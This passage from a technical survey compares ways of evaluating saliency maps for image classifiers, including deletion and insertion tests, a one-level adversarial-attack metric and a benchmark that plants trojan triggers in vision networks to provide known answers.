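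Picard and colleagues then compared more than 15 attribution methods on an ImageNet network, using 11 replacements. The deletion ranking changed a great deal from one replacement to another. The insertion ranking was much steadier, but for a worrying reason. Insertion starts from an image in which every pixel has been replaced, and 80% of its score came from steps at which the image was still far from natural. According to Picard and colleagues, maps score well on this test mainly by getting the network out of this state quickly.

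A map can also score highly without being a good explanation. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong map that can outperform leading methods on such measures. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimised the insertion score directly and found that even black inputs without content can produce high confidence. Researchers still use the tests. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) measures faithfulness as the insertion score minus the deletion score, but alters the images in two ways because the results depend on how they are altered.

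### Testing maps with a one-level attack

Nieradzik and colleagues avoid the holes with a metric that starts from an image changed by an FGSM attack of one brightness level. The metric undoes the attack step by step, in the order given by the map under test, and the score is the area under the curve of the class probability. A good map restores the probability early. The image looks natural throughout, and the probability rose or stayed level in 97% of the steps, compared with 67% for insertion on a black canvas.

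They tested 14 attribution methods and two controls, an edge detector and a map of random numbers, on three datasets and five convolutional networks. These are some of the average scores:

| Map | One-level attack (higher is better) | Insertion on a blur (higher is better) | Insertion on black (higher is better) | Deletion to black (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.562 | 0.707 | 0.561 | 0.295 |
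| Plain gradient | 0.544 | 0.638 | 0.371 | 0.293 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.488 | 0.712 | 0.532 | 0.295 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.477 | 0.786 | 0.694 | 0.310 |
| Edge detector | 0.315 | 0.564 | 0.401 | 0.332 |
| Random numbers | 0.281 | 0.528 | 0.302 | 0.302 |

SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, ranked first in almost all the 15 combinations of dataset and network. Nieradzik and colleagues call it the best map currently available. The controls are strong evidence against deletion as a test, because a random map did better than Grad-CAM on average and came last in only two of the 15 deletion rankings. With the one-level attack, the random map came last and the edge detector second to last in all 15 combinations.

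The plain gradient's rank depends almost entirely on the test. It is second of the 14 methods under the one-level attack and last on both insertion tests, and on a black canvas it does worse than the edge detector. Much of this follows from how the one-level metric works. For the three-pixel image with the gradient (4, −2, 1), changing every pixel by r lowers the margin by 7r. Undoing the changes restores 4r at pixel 1, 2r at pixel 2 and r at pixel 3. The order 1, 2, 3 recovers 57%, 86% and 100% of the loss. Every other order is slower, so in a linear network no map can beat the plain gradient on this metric.

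The metric therefore favours attack maps, or at least ℓ2 ones. Nieradzik and colleagues tested no attack map, but in a linear region an FGM map ranks the pixels exactly as the gradient does, so the two would tie. At a budget of one brightness level, most networks are probably close enough to linear for the tie to hold roughly. An attack map would score well because it ranks pixels much as the gradient does, so its score gives no reason to run the attack instead of using the gradient.

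The SmoothGrad tuning example fits this pattern. Of four noise levels, the lowest scored best on the metric, and at that level SmoothGrad is nearly a plain gradient. The highest scored best on deletion, though it filled the map with grid artefacts. The low-noise map looks much better, but a measure of local sensitivity would be expected to rank it first.

Replacing the one-step attack with PGD did not change the ranking, but it raised the share of chest X-rays on which the attack succeeded from 95.8% to 100%. This matters because the metric has to skip images that the attack fails to change. The metric's rankings were also somewhat more consistent across datasets and networks than those from the other tests, with an average rank correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.43 for insertion on a blur and 0.24 for deletion.

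Nieradzik and colleagues note that deletion to black can count as an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of all 255 levels. By that measure, the tests in the table differ in both the size and naturalness of their perturbations. A ranking of explanation methods can depend on perturbation size, just as a heatmap can. The one-level score is relevant to how tiny changes affect the network, while a removal test, despite its faults, is closer to showing what happens when part of the object disappears.

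### Finding a planted fault

None of these tests has a known right answer. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) created known answers by planting faults called trojans in a network. They added small patches to a few training images and changed the labels, so that the network learned, for example, to label anything with a smiley emoji a bullfrog. This worked on 95.8% of test images. When the network predicts "bullfrog" for a wallet with an emoji on it, a good map should highlight the emoji.

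They ran 16 attribution methods from the Captum library on 100 such images for each of two networks, and computed the correlation between each map and the true position of the patch. The control was an edge detector, which ignores the network. Only occlusion, which covers one area of the image at a time and records the change in the output, beat the edge detector consistently. The plain gradient, LIME and a sampling estimate of Shapley values were among five methods that beat it on average, by modest margins. Integrated gradients and the three SHAP variants did not beat it on average.

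The method that needed the least compute thus did better than several grounded ones, but the way signs were handled may have helped it. Captum returns absolute values for the plain gradient by default and signed values for integrated gradients. Suppose the patch covers two of four pixels, and a map gives those two 1 and −1 and the others 0. The map puts all its weight on the patch, but its correlation with the patch is 0. With absolute values, the correlation would be 1. The test design probably also favored occlusion, since covering an area is a natural way to find a patch. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion works poorly on features that are very small or very large.

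The benchmark did not include any attack maps. With a small ℓ2 budget, an attack map would probably have scored about the same as the gradient of the margin. But the benchmark does show a more promising use of attacks. An attribution method can only highlight a trigger in an image that already contains it, and someone looking for an unknown fault may not have such an image. Casper and colleagues therefore also tested methods that create pictures of possible triggers from scratch. Groups of 100 people looked at each method's pictures and tried to pick the real trigger from eight options.

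People identified the trigger most often, 47% of the time, with adversarial patches made by altering the internal activations of an image generator. Guessing would give 12.5%. Adversarial patches made without a generator reached 30%, and showing people the pictures from all nine methods together gave 49%. No method worked reliably when the trigger was a visual style, such as the texture of jelly beans, instead of an object. Trojans are unusually strong associations, so real faults may be harder to find. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) also uses planted triggers as the known answer, in its case for testing attribution maps.

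### Recent comparisons

Santos, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial training and attribution methods enable evaluation of robustness and interpretability*, compared six attribution methods by how much more weight each put on the object than on the background, using hand-drawn outlines for 1,200 photographs. The object-to-background ratio was higher for adversarially trained networks with every method except guided backpropagation. In those networks, it also rose significantly with the network's confidence for three methods: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, and the gradient multiplied by the input. By this measure, the plain gradient and integrated gradients are among the more dependable methods. But the measure assumes that a confident network relies on the object, which is one of the things a saliency map is supposed to show.

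Santos and colleagues did not test an attack map either, and there seems to be no comparison from 2025 or 2026 that shows the perturbation itself next to a plain gradient. The closest are comparisons of path methods, in which the fastest method, MFABA, hardly improved on the gradient.

Some recent work combines attacks with the slower methods, LIME and SHAP. Both replace the parts of the image that they hide, which creates the same unnatural inputs as the deletion test. *Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors* (2025) fills the hidden parts from an adversarial version of the image, which looks almost the same as the original. Altering the regions that this version of LIME ranked highest lowered the detectors' accuracy by a further 10.5% on average compared with ordinary LIME, and by up to 18.5%. SHAP also improved in most cases. The attack makes LIME's explanations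 more accurate but adds to the running time.
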